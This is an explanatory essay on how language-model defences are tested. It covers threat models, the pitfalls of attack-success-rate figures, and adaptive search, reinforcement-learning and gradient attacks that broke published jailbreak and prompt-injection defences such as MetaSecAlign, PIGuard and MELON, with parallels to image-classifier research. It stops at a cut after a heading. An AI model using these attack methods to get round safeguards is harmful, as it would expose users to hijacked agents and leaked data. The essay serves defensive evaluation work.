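# Testing language-model defences: who may attack them, with what access, and what the result proves

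## What a claim of robustness says

Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers forbid some uses, such as help with making weapons, and build in defences, or safeguards, to enforce these bans. A defence is robust if it holds against people who try to get round it. To test this, developers, academics and government institutes have people or programs attack it, a practice called red teaming. They often report the result as a single number, the attack success rate. The same rate can mean very different things depending on who attacked, what they knew, what they could see and how long they tried.

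### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a model to do what its developer forbids. For example, a school's AI homework tutor may be allowed to explain a method but not to give away the answer. A pupil jailbreaks it if she gets the answer by claiming to be the teacher and saying she needs to check the answer key. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) define this formally in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research. The attacker rewords a request that the model would normally refuse, and the attack succeeds if a judge finds that the reply fulfils the original request. The judge uses the original because the reworded version may no longer show what the attacker wanted.

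A jailbreak may work on one forbidden request and fail on the next. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works across a wide range of them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Claude's developer Anthropic, reserves the term for a method that reliably gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a field and draws out detailed, specific harmful information. The paper concentrates on universal jailbreaks because a layperson attempting a complicated technical process needs help at many steps and cannot check the answers, so a single lucky reply would be of little use.

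In a prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who plants instructions in material that the model reads for a user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of recruiting software that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in his CV that orders the model to approve him for interview, and the model obeys. The model receives the instruction and the CV as one run of text, and it only predicts what text comes next. Programmers can fix a similar flaw in databases by keeping commands and data strictly apart. David C thinks prompt injection may never be fixed as completely, and he warns buyers against any product whose vendor claims to "stop" it.

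Jailbreaks and injections also harm different people. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) points out that jailbreaks mostly concern content that could harm the public, whereas injections harm the user, for example by leaking private data, deleting files or sending unauthorised emails. A low success rate for one kind of attack is weak evidence of a low rate for the other.

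### What developers put in the way

The simplest defence is a system prompt, text that the developer places before the conversation, instructing the model to refuse certain requests or to treat a pasted document only as data. The developer can also train the model itself on examples of attacks and proper refusals. According to Xu and colleagues, this training adds little overhead once the model is in use, but the developer has to repeat it for every model.

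A classifier is a separate model that reads inputs or outputs and blocks those it rates as harmful. Sharma and colleagues built a system with two classifiers. One checks the user's message. The other scores the partial reply after each new token (a word or piece of a word) and cuts the reply off once the score passes a threshold.

Enforcement acts on the account instead of the text. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that suspends an account after repeated suspicious requests, then warns the user, then bans the account, and reports the worst cases to the authorities. Identity checks make it hard for banned users to return under a new name. The developer also pays for reports of jailbreaks and retrains its models every 24 hours on those it learns of, so an attacker may face a different defence from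 one day to the next. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, a guide from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, gives these layers separate names. System safeguards act on someone who already has access, access safeguards keep people out, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two working over time.

### The attacker in five parts

A threat model is the stated set of assumptions about the attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats it as part of the defence itself. Without one, either no experiment could refute the developer's claim or a trivial one could, because an attacker with no limits could rewrite the model. The paper is mainly about programs that label images, but its reasoning also applies to language models.

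Carlini and colleagues list the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For a product that people reach through accounts, it helps to split the capabilities further, which gives five parts:

- the goal, meaning what counts as success: one forbidden answer, say, or most of the answers that a long task requires, or a stranger's private email
- knowledge of the model and the defence before the attack starts (security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows the design, a rule called Kerckhoffs's principle)
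- feedback, which is what the attacker learns from each attempt
- effort, in hours, money, skill, computing power or number of queries
- exposure to enforcement, that is, what the provider can do to an attacker it notices

The last two are easy to treat as one. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) does so deliberately, using one cap on the number of queries to represent both the attacker's costs and the risk that repeated suspicious queries give the attacker away. Clymer and colleagues keep the two separate. In their main test the developer bans nobody, because testers who kept losing their accounts would spend less time looking for jailbreaks. Instead, the developer tells testers when they would have been banned and adds time to their score. A separate team measures how long it takes to regain access after a ban, which determines how much time is added.

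They also define their attacker more precisely than most published claims do, as a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt at misuse counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. Readers can therefore disagree with the specific numbers.

### What the attacker can see

Researchers often distinguish white-box access, which means full knowledge of the model and the defence, from black-box access, which means sending inputs and seeing outputs. Black-box access covers a wide range of levels, and the differences between them matter.

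| Level of access | What the attacker sees | Who might have it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights and internals | Everything, including the model's parameters and its internal states during a reply | The developer's own staff; anyone, if the developer has published the weights |
| Numerical scores | The reply plus figures such as the probability of each possible next token, or a classifier's confidence | Customers of a service that returns such figures |
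| Text output | The reply alone | An ordinary user |
| A bare "blocked" signal | Whether the attempt got through | A user whose message a classifier has stopped |
| No queries | Nothing until the real attack | Someone who plants text for a stranger's model to read |

Each reduction in access makes a working attack harder to find. With the internals, an attacker can calculate which changes to an input push the model towards the forbidden reply. With only the scores, the attacker can still try a change and see whether it helped a little. An attacker who sees only "blocked" cannot tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt. Xu and colleagues credit the success of one large family of attacks to exposed scores and internals, which they say make the search efficient. Even so, most of the attacks they catalogue need only black-box access.

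An attacker who cannot query the defended model can still develop an attack on a different model and hope that it carries over. Researchers call this a transfer attack. The ladder also does not specify how much the attacker knows. An attacker may have read a complete description of the classifier and still see only "blocked" when using it.

### The form of the claim

With these parts in place, a developer can state a robustness claim exactly. No attacker in class A, spending at most B, reaches goal G more often than rate r. In symbols:

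for every attacker a in A whose cost is at most B, P(a reaches G) ≤ r

A contains the assumptions about knowledge, feedback and exposure to enforcement, and B is the limit on effort. Because the claim is about every attacker, one counterexample refutes it, and no number of agreeing cases proves it.

If r is zero, a single success refutes the claim. If r is 2%, one lucky success does not, but an attacker who succeeds more than 2% of the time does. Someone who invents a jailbreak that works every time they repeat it is such an attacker. Carlini and colleagues insist that a counterexample must fall within the stated threat model, here A and B. An attack outside it may show that a defence has little practical use, but it does not refute the developer's claim.

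A failed attack, by contrast, does not prove that a defence is secure. In *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, Herley (2016) argues that, in computer security generally, observation can show that something is insecure but never that it is secure. He had used a password of six lowercase characters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, perhaps because nobody could guess it or perhaps because nobody tried. Nasr and colleagues draw the same conclusion for language models, where a test can at best "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

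How strongly failed attacks support a claim of robustness depends on how the testers chose them. If 300 independent attempts of one kind all fail, the testers can be 95% confident that this kind of attempt succeeds less than about 1% of the time. That result applies only to further attempts of the same kind, but an attacker can try other kinds and will use whichever works. Carlini and colleagues give the extreme example of a system that fails on one in a billion random inputs. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but someone searching for it may find it.

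Static tests, which replay a fixed list of known attacks, measure an average over the list, whereas the claim concerns the worst attacker in A. The attacks on the list succeeded against earlier models, and the developer may have trained the new defence on them or on similar ones. An adaptive attacker studies the defence and designs or adjusts the attack to suit it. Carlini and colleagues considered tests without such attackers to be "of very limited utility", and later results support this view. When Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences adaptively, one that had reported a 2% attack success rate on a static test failed 96% of the time.

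A static test is still useful. If old attacks succeed, the developer has learned with little effort that the claim is false. If they fail, the result supports a narrower claim, in which A contains only people who copy known jailbreaks from the internet. Such people exist, and stopping them is useful, but few developers limit their announcements to this claim.

### Two per cent of what?

A company sells access to a hypothetical chatbot, Tansy, through ordinary accounts. A classifier reads every message and every reply, blocks those that would help someone make dangerous chemicals, and shows the user only the word "blocked". The company suspends accounts that trigger the classifier too often. It reports "2% attack success" in its launch announcement and gives no further detail.

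Very different tests could have produced that 2% figure. The maker may have replayed 500 known jailbreaks once each, and ten of them worked. Or it may have given a team of paid specialists a week to get answers to 50 forbidden requests, and they got one. The second result would be far more reassuring.

A reader first needs to know what an attack success rate is a percentage of. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) note in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published rates usually give the share of goals that attackers reached, rather than the share of attempts that succeeded, and that researchers differ in how many tries they allow per goal. In one published comparison, a new method scored 89% and an older one 31%, but the first score used the most promising of 392 replies to each request and the second used a single reply. A request that gets through 1% of the time has a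 98% chance of getting through at least once in 392 tries.

Suppose Tansy's 2% is a rate per single try, averaged over 100 forbidden requests. If each request has the same 2% chance on every try, and the tries are independent, an attacker who tries each one 200 times will get answers to about 98 of them. If instead two requests always succeed and the other 98 never do, the average is still 2%, but the attacker will have only two answers after 200 tries at each. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this in Llama 2, an older model from Meta. At most settings the success rate for a single reply stayed near 20%, while the rate for the best of 49 replies rose as the settings made the replies more varied. Repeating undisguised requests 50 times succeeded on 83% of them, while an earlier study, with a slightly different judge, had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods.

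Then there is the judge, which is often another language model. Its errors feed straight into the result:

measured rate = (share of real successes it recognises × true rate) + (share of failures it takes for successes × (1 − true rate))

Tansy's 2% could come from a true rate of 4% if the judge missed half of the real successes and made no other mistakes. It could also come from a perfect defence if the judge wrongly flagged 2% of harmless replies. At rates this low, small errors by the judge can account for the whole figure.

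The result also depends on the test requests. When Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten supposedly forbidden requests about political activities from a published test, they found one clear violation of the developer's policy, seven borderline cases and two requests that broke no rule. Harmless requests raise the attack success rate, because a good classifier lets them through. With a figure as low as Tansy's, the greater worry is that the maker may have chosen requests the underlying model would have refused anyway, leaving the classifier little to block.

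The announcement also leaves out all five parts of the threat model. A reader cannot tell whether the attackers prepared their attacks on Tansy or on another model, whether they knew how the classifier worked, whether they saw its scores or only a "blocked" message, when they gave up, or whether the maker suspended their accounts as it would a customer's. Readers also cannot compare Tansy's 2% with a rival's 5% unless both sets of attackers had equal budgets.

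Finally, a classifier that blocks every message has an attack success rate of zero, so the reader needs to know how many legitimate requests Tansy blocks. Sharma and colleagues report that the later version of their own classifiers raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. The earlier prototype, which people had spent thousands of hours attacking, refused far more often. Tansy's maker would have to say whether its customers get the same classifier that scored 2%.

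## Twelve published defences, attacked again

In October 2025, Nasr and thirteen colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and other institutions reported attacks on twelve defences that had already been published as papers or released as products. Earlier evaluations had reported attack success rates close to zero for most of the twelve. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The paper later appeared at USENIX Security 2026, a leading computer security conference.

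The paper's title mentions both jailbreaks and prompt injections, but the team tested ten of the defences against injections and only two against jailbreaks. The study is therefore much better evidence about whether attackers can hijack an assistant than about whether they can get a chatbot to help with weapons.

### Who attacked, and with what

The study considers attackers who have white-box access, who see replies with numerical scores, or who see replies alone. The team set no limit on computing power, so the results show whether somebody could break a defence but give little indication of how many people would have enough computing power to do it.

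Three of the four kinds of attacker are programs that run the same loop: propose texts, score their effect on the target, keep the promising ones and try again. The gradient attack uses the target model's internals, so it needs white-box access. The reinforcement-learning attack trains a language model to write better attacks by rewarding it for progress, over 32 sessions of five attempts for each target. That attacking model was given the method section of the defence's paper. It was a closed model without safety training, so an outsider would need a substitute. The search attack has Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite earlier attempts while another model grades them from 1 to 10, and it stops after 800 queries.

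The remaining attackers were more than 500 people in an online competition with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. They planted text for an AI agent (a model that can act through tools such as email) to find. After each attempt they could see the agent's reasoning and actions, which an intruder who plants text in a stranger's inbox cannot see. But they did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence.

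No defence faced all four attacks. The team used the gradient attack only on RPO, a jailbreak defence that adds optimised protective text to the prompt. They used reinforcement learning on RPO and three others, and search on the remaining eight, in most cases along with human attackers. The results therefore include little white-box testing. The team also did not test any single defence at all three levels of access, so a reader cannot tell how much a defence would gain if its owner hid the scores.

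### What happened to each kind of defence

Most of the injection tests used AgentDojo, a public test in which an agent does office chores with email, calendars and files, and an attacker plants text to make it do something else. The team used 80 scenarios, each pairing a user's task with an attacker's. The search attack counted as successful on a scenario if any of its queries made the agent carry out the attacker's task, so its success rates are shares of scenarios, not of queries.

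The simplest defences only change the prompt. Spotlighting marks the outside text so that the model can tell it from the user's instructions, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. Static attacks had success rates as low as 1% against these two defences, but the search attack had a success rate above 95% against each.

Defences that train the model did no better. MetaSecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B trained to ignore planted instructions, was the defence whose attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%; the 2% came from AgentDojo's static attacks. StruQ, which trains a model to keep instructions and data apart, failed in every case the team tried, although the attacker only had to make the model print a set phrase. Circuit Breakers, the other jailbreak defence, failed on 100% of requests from HarmBench, a standard list of harmful requests. Nasr and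 colleagues blame training on fixed examples, drawing on work on image classifiers.

The StruQ test also showed that automated scoring can mislead. In one version, the attacking program found a way to score highly that revealed nothing about the defence. The team advises reading the attacks as well as counting them.

Four of the defences are classifiers that look for injections: Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard, Google's Model Armor and PIGuard. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, the study reports attack success rates above 90% against the first three (two are rounded to 90% in the detailed results) and 71% against PIGuard. The attacker saw each classifier's confidence score as well as its verdict. These figures therefore apply to an attacker who can practise on the classifier and see its scores, and one without the scores might do worse. Human attackers also produced 123 successful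 injections against the classifiers.

The last two defences rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats the text as hostile if the model fails to repeat the key. The reinforcement-learning attack got past this check and made the target model do a different task from the one its user had set, with over 80% accuracy. The attack achieved about the same accuracy against an undefended model.

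MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request swapped for a neutral one. If the agent makes the same tool calls anyway, they probably came from planted text. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reported a 0.32% attack success rate on OpenAI's GPT-4o for a version with extra protective prompting. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, the search attack succeeded on 76% of scenarios when the attacker knew nothing about MELON, and on 95% when the attacker knew its design and code. The attack alone doesn't explain the rise from 0.32% to 95%, because the agent and the version of MELON also changed. On the same Llama model, an old static attack succeeded on 23% of scenarios, so the search attack roughly quadrupled the rate when the attacker knew the design and code.

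Some later papers describe the result as more uniform than it was. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), which proposes new injection detectors, reports that the study's attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against all twelve defences. PIGuard is one exception, at 71%, and the Data Sentinel figure measures something else.

### Why the figures do not rank the defences

The AgentDojo results give a fairer before-and-after comparison than the headline figures do, because Nasr and colleagues ran both an old attack template and the new search against the same agent, protected by each defence in turn. They also ran the search against a second agent, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini.

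| Defence | Old template, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
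| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

Spotlighting has the worst result of the seven defences on Gemini and the best on GPT-5 Mini, so results on one model are not a reliable guide to choosing a defence for another. Small gaps between defences mean little, because the test used 80 scenarios and the team reports a lot of variation between runs of the search.

With no defence in place, the old template never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, while the search had a 75% success rate. A researcher who added any of these defences to that model and replayed the template would have measured a 0% success rate and might well have credited the defence. The team believe a bigger budget, perhaps spent on several searches in parallel, would work better against GPT-5 Mini, but they did not test this, and most of their searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

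PIGuard did better, but with it switched on, the Gemini agent completed 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%. Nasr and colleagues write that all the classifiers substantially harm usefulness, although by their own figures PromptGuard lowered the Gemini agent's completion rate by only two percentage points. They also doubt that the resistance they saw would last if the owner tuned the classifier to raise fewer false alarms.

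The study reports least on how much effort and money the attacks took. The median number of queries before the search found a working attack was 13 for Gemini with no defence, 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard. It was 37 for MetaSecAlign, against 14 for the ordinary Llama model. So some defences slowed the attacker down by tens of queries, but these medians leave out every scenario on which the search failed. The study does not report how much money, computing time or human work each break took. A defence that raises the cost of an attack from one dollar to a thousand could be well worth having, but it would still be listed as broken in these results.

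The comparison between people and programs has similar gaps. On 29 scenarios that both had tried, the search succeeded on 69% and the competitors on 100%. But the competitors were credited with a scenario if any one of several hundred people succeeded, while the search had one run per scenario. Only three people tried all 29. One succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The results are good evidence that a large group of people will find a successful attack, but much weaker evidence that a given expert will do better than the search.

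Counting by submission gives a different result again. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of the competitors' submissions worked without MELON and 0.4% worked with it, a large reduction. On another Gemini model, the rate rose from 9.3% to 23.8% when PromptGuard was added. A filter can hardly make an agent easier to hijack, so the rise is more likely due to the competition rewarding short attacks. People who had found one that worked would have kept submitting shorter versions of it, and every success counted.

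### The defences the team left out

Nasr and colleagues did not test defences in which the agent settles its plan before it reads any outside text, of which CaMeL is the best known. Planted text cannot add a step to a plan that already exists, so these defences would have blocked the attack by design in most of the 80 scenarios. The team say that such defences suit only some tasks and make the agent noticeably less useful. That may be right, but five of the team's fourteen members also wrote the CaMeL paper. Because of the omission, the results do not show that every known defence against injection fails.

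*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) addresses this gap by setting out a test for CaMeL and for Progent, an open-source system that checks an agent's actions against a policy. The attacker knows the policy and adapts to it, and the tester records how often the system stops to ask the user for approval. The paper treats the outcome as open. If these systems keep attack success near zero against a strong adaptive attacker, researchers will have some basis for the confidence they now place in them.

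### Eight more defences, and a different attacker

Earlier in 2025, Zhan, Fang and colleagues had reached a similar result by other means in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They gave their attacker white-box access to both the agent and the defence. They tested three defences that detect injections, four that change the input (such as by adding a warning to the model or paraphrasing the outside text) and one that retrains the model. Their 100 test cases came from a larger public set. The attacker tried to make the agent do direct harm, such as making a payment, in half of the cases and steal the user's data in the other half.

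On an agent built on Vicuna-7B, a small open model, the ordinary attacks succeeded in 56% of cases with no defence and 12% with the best one. On a Llama 3 8B agent, they succeeded in 9% of cases with no defence and fewer with one. Once the team adapted the attack to each defence, the success rate passed 50% for every combination of agent and defence they tested. They left two defences out of the Llama tests because that agent's format already separates outside text from the rest.

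One of the eight was Protect AI's detector, which the later study also broke. It flagged 61 of the 100 original attacks, but after the attacks were adapted, it flagged 1 on the Vicuna agent and 10 on the Llama agent. One team worked from the model's internals and the other from replies and scores, so this detector's failure is unlikely to depend on one attack method.

The study supports narrower conclusions than its title implies. Both agents ran on very small models, and an attacker rarely has access to the internals of a commercial product. Zhan and colleagues compare their adapted attacks with ordinary attacks on an undefended agent, not with equally optimised ones, so their figures cannot show whether the defences made a determined attacker's job harder. They also did not measure how the defences affect normal use.

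### How the defenders responded

The clearest reply is a concession by Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025). They first released *Meta-SecAlign* in July 2025 under a title that called the model "a secure foundation LLM", but by September 2026 they had revised the paper and dropped that phrase. The paper now states that the model "cannot resist strong adaptive attacks" and cites the search attack among its evidence.

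The defence's threat model assumes an attacker who can edit the outside text and who knows the user's request and the format of the prompt. The search attack fits that description, so it was a fair test and the 96% counts against the defence.

The revised paper also reports the defenders' own adaptive test, a white-box gradient attack on a set of instruction-following tasks. The attack succeeded in 47.1% of cases against MetaSecAlign, compared with 53.8% for its predecessor and 98.1% for the undefended model. That is a real improvement, and it supports the view that the training makes attacks harder. The result also shows that an adaptive test is not necessarily a strong one. The defenders' attack had full access to the model's internals, yet it succeeded about half as often as the search, which had no such access. The tasks differ, so the two rates are not strictly comparable, but the defence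 would have looked much stronger if the defenders had reported only their own test.

Chen and colleagues still partly maintain the larger claim. In their conclusion, they call the model "robust and powerful enough for secure agentic use", which is hard to reconcile with the limitations they list a few lines later. They point readers who want protection from stronger attacks to newer work, including a training method called SecPO. Chawin Sitawarin, who built the search attack, co-wrote this proposed successor to StruQ. He also co-wrote StruQ itself and the paper that broke it.

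Chaowei Xiao and Ning Zhang, who co-wrote PIGuard, have also turned to adaptive testing. In *AutoDojo*, they worked with Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) to build attacks that adapt to the defence, and the paper's subtitle refers to exposing "superficial defenses". The paper uses the same method that produced the 71% figure, though it does not respond to that figure directly.

Zhu and colleagues would have better grounds to object to the attack on MELON. Their paper assumes an attacker who can plant text but cannot see what goes into or comes out of the model inside the agent, whereas the search attack used the model's outputs to improve its attempts. Under the rule from Carlini and colleagues that a counterexample must stay within the stated threat model, the attack arguably does not refute the original claim. Even so, the assumption gives users little protection in practice, because anyone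 who can set up a similar agent can practise on it in private, watch everything it does, and then plant only the finished text.

A separate test suggests that such practice takes little expertise. *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, a workshop paper, gave ordinary coding assistants such as Claude Code the code of three defences, including Data Sentinel and MELON. The assistants worked out the defences' hidden prompts and assumptions and wrote attacks based on them, which raised attack success rates by up to 50–60%.

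All these results concern defences and models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models seem harder to hijack. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reuses the 80 AgentDojo scenarios against Gemini Flash 3.6, including the protections that Google runs around it. Its attacker broke 6 scenarios within 25 queries. In the 2025 study, the search broke undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro on every scenario, and on about half of them within 13 queries. The two teams used different attack programs, and the newer paper reports that earlier adaptive attacks are hard to reproduce, so the contrast is only suggestive. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the most resistant model in the 2026 paper's main test, which used other scenarios. It withstood 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries, and 66% at the full budget.

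## How much the attacker should know about the defence

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knew everything about it except the key. Claude Shannon later shortened the rule to "the enemy knows the system". Cryptographers widely accept it, and Nasr and colleagues cite it as a reason to let attackers adapt to a defence's design. For language models, the dispute is mostly about how far to apply the rule, particularly whether testers should give the attacker the model's weights when real attackers don't have them.

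### Keys and designs

An army can replace a lost cipher key the same day. But if its security depends on keeping the cipher machine's design secret, one captured machine ruins that security, and designing another may take years.

Carlini and colleagues apply this to machine learning by setting two conditions for an acceptable secret. The defender must be able to replace it quickly if it leaks, and an attacker who queries the system must not be able to work it out. A new random number drawn for each input meets both conditions. A fixed random offset added to every output fails the second, because an attacker who knows what the output should have been can subtract that from the actual output to find the offset.

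To protect a defence, a secret also has to be something the attacker needs. Data Sentinel's key is easy to change, but the attack that beat it redefined the model's task and didn't need the key. MELON's hidden request is just as easy to change, but the search attack succeeded on most scenarios without knowing about it. With a good cipher, by contrast, nobody has a practical way to read the message without the key.

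The weights of a closed model are harder to classify as either design or key. They are secret, like a key, but replacing them can take months of training. A small classifier that its owner retrains every day is more like a key, although yesterday's attack may still work on today's version. Kerckhoffs's principle requires testers to reveal the design to the attacker, but it doesn't settle whether they should also hand over the weights.

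Carlini and colleagues have a separate argument for handing them over. An attacker with white-box access can do everything that an attacker with black-box access can do, and more. It follows that

success of the best black-box attack ≤ success of the best white-box attack

so a defence that withstands every white-box attack also withstands every black-box one. The reverse does not hold. But testers never measure the best white-box attack. They measure the best one they managed to find, which may be much worse, and research on image classifiers shows how far apart the two can be.

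### What happened with image classifiers

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model give the wrong answer, such as a photo of a cat with slightly changed pixels that a classifier labels as a dog. Attackers with white-box access usually find the changes with the gradient, which shows, for each pixel, how much the classifier's error would grow if that pixel changed slightly. They change the pixels in the direction that raises the error, recompute the gradient and repeat. Researchers report the classifier's accuracy under attack, so low accuracy means a weak defence.

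In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. The designers of all nine claimed robustness against white-box attackers. Seven of the defences worked by making the gradient useless, and the team broke six of these completely and one partly.

One of the seven, thermometer encoding, shows how a defence can hide the signal that guides an attacker's search while leaving the weakness in place. It replaces each pixel's brightness, a number from 0 to 1, with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and so does any other brightness above 0.6 and up to 0.7. A tiny change within that range doesn't change the code, so the gradient there is zero and an attacker who relies on it cannot tell whether to make the pixel brighter or darker. But a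 small change across a boundary, such as from 0.69 to 0.71, still alters the code and may alter the model's answer.

The paper that introduced thermometer encoding reported 50% accuracy on a standard set of small photos when its own attack could change each pixel by about 3% of the brightness range. Athalye and colleagues used a smooth approximation of the encoding to estimate the gradient, and their attack reduced accuracy to zero. The original paper also reported 80% accuracy when the encoding was combined with adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacks that the developer generates during training. The new attack reduced this to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding held at about 50%, so the encoding had made the model easier to attack. The developers had trained the combined model against a weak attack, and it had learned to resist only that attack.

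When the inventors attacked the combined version with images prepared on a different model, accuracy dropped to 67%, lower than the 80% they had measured with full access to the defence. The best full-access attack would have lowered accuracy at least as far, because the attacker could have used the same images. Athalye and colleagues list a weaker result with full access among five warning signs of a hidden gradient. Another is that random guessing finds mistakes that the gradient search misses. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warned that some defences hide the gradient without showing the five signs.

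Defences can also hide the gradient with randomness. One of the seven defences resized and padded each image at random before classifying it. Its inventors measured 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and considered a stronger one computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack by averaging over the random choices, and accuracy fell to zero.

By 2020 nearly all new defences came with adaptive tests, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen of these defences from the main conferences and bypassed all of them. Their attacks used no new techniques and were simpler than the ones the defenders had tried. Many defenders had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without working out how to adapt it to their own. All but one group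 of defenders replied when the team sent them the results, and all who replied accepted that the attacks worked.

Tramèr and colleagues also found that attacks using only the model's scores or final answers sometimes did better than gradient attacks, even when the attacker had access to the gradient. This can also happen with language models. The search attack beat MetaSecAlign more often than the defenders' own gradient attack did. White-box testing should let attackers use the internals if they help, without restricting them to gradient attacks, which would test only one method.

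Adversarial training is the main defence left from this period. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), it still holds up in tests, but it becomes hard to apply as models grow, protects only against the kind of attack used in training and lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) argue that language-model research risks repeating the earlier pattern, in which defences looked effective until someone tested them properly.

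### What real attackers do

The main objection to white-box testing is that it measures resistance to attackers who may not exist. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) examines a common justification for the image research, in which an attacker makes tiny changes to a stop sign so that self-driving cars ignore it. Such an attack takes skill and may fail on the real car. Knocking the sign over is easier, requires no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. The team looked for a real product whose attackers would have to make unnoticeable changes, and found none. People who pirate a pay-per-view boxing match, for example, crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers accept the visible changes.

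This objection is more about what attackers may do than about what they know. The image researchers gave attackers too much knowledge but too little freedom. In most language-model tests the attacker can write any text, so the complaint about freedom has less force, but the complaint about knowledge still applies.

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues concluded that actual attackers use simple tactics. The team included researchers from Meta, the security company Norton and two universities. Their evidence included 100 phishing pages designed to evade detection and the entries to a 2021 anti-phishing contest. They could not identify a single attacker who computed gradients, according to the summary in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023). *A No-Defense Defense Against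 Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same argument about software that watches networks for intruders. An intruder cannot see inside such software and usually cannot query it, so the practical attacks are simple changes made blind.

Of the 34 published jailbreak methods that Xu and colleagues catalogue, 25 need only queries to the target, three also use a stand-in model, and six need white-box access. Researchers invented most of these methods, so the count shows what is possible with each level of access, not what criminals choose. But a person who can jailbreak a chatbot by rewording a request has little reason to compute an attack.

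The evidence on real attackers has limits, though, because it comes from phishing and similar fields, where simple tactics still worked and attackers had no reason to try harder ones. If a developer blocks the simple tactics, some attackers may give up and others may turn to harder methods. The records are also incomplete, because a provider that finds a jailbreak in its logs often cannot tell from the text how the author came up with it.

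An attacker without gradients may also find the same weaknesses. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) answers the objection to white-box testing by supposing an attacker who repeatedly makes random changes and keeps the best. That attacker follows much the same strategy as one with gradients but searches more blindly. On this view, gradients let a developer find in days weaknesses that outsiders might find in months. This is a good reason for developers to run white-box tests on closed products. It doesn't show that outsiders could find every weakness these tests reveal, since some searches may be too slow to finish without gradients.

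Carlini and colleagues, who usually take the other side of this argument, accept that how to test a defence should depend on its purpose. They contrast a spam filter whose attackers cannot access the model with the vision system of a self-driving car, where the worst case matters even if nobody is trying to cause it.

### A defence that fails against insiders

A defence that fails against an attacker who knows everything about it can still be worth having. Suppose that 1,000 customers try to misuse Tansy, the hypothetical chatbot, in a month: 950 paste in jailbreaks they found online, 40 adjust them by trial and error, and 10 have a copy of Tansy's classifier to practise on. If the classifier stops everyone in the first group, half of the second and nobody in the third, it stops 970 of the 1,000. A white-box test of the same classifier would show a 100% attack success rate. Both figures are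 correct, but the second would be a poor reason to remove the classifier.

Gilmer and colleagues make a similar point about malware detectors. Companies often use them where attackers have little to gain, assuming that a determined attacker can fool them. Nasr and colleagues accept that the injection classifiers they broke can still block some unsophisticated attacks.

Tansy may not keep stopping 970 of its 1,000 customers. If one of the ten experts posts a universal jailbreak that anyone can copy, the other 990 customers can use it the next day. Tansy's protection against ordinary users then depends on how quickly its maker finds the post and fixes the fault. Stopping 97% of customers is a good result if the forbidden replies are homework answers, but if they are instructions for making a nerve agent, the 3% who get through might be all that matters.

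### Practising on someone else's model

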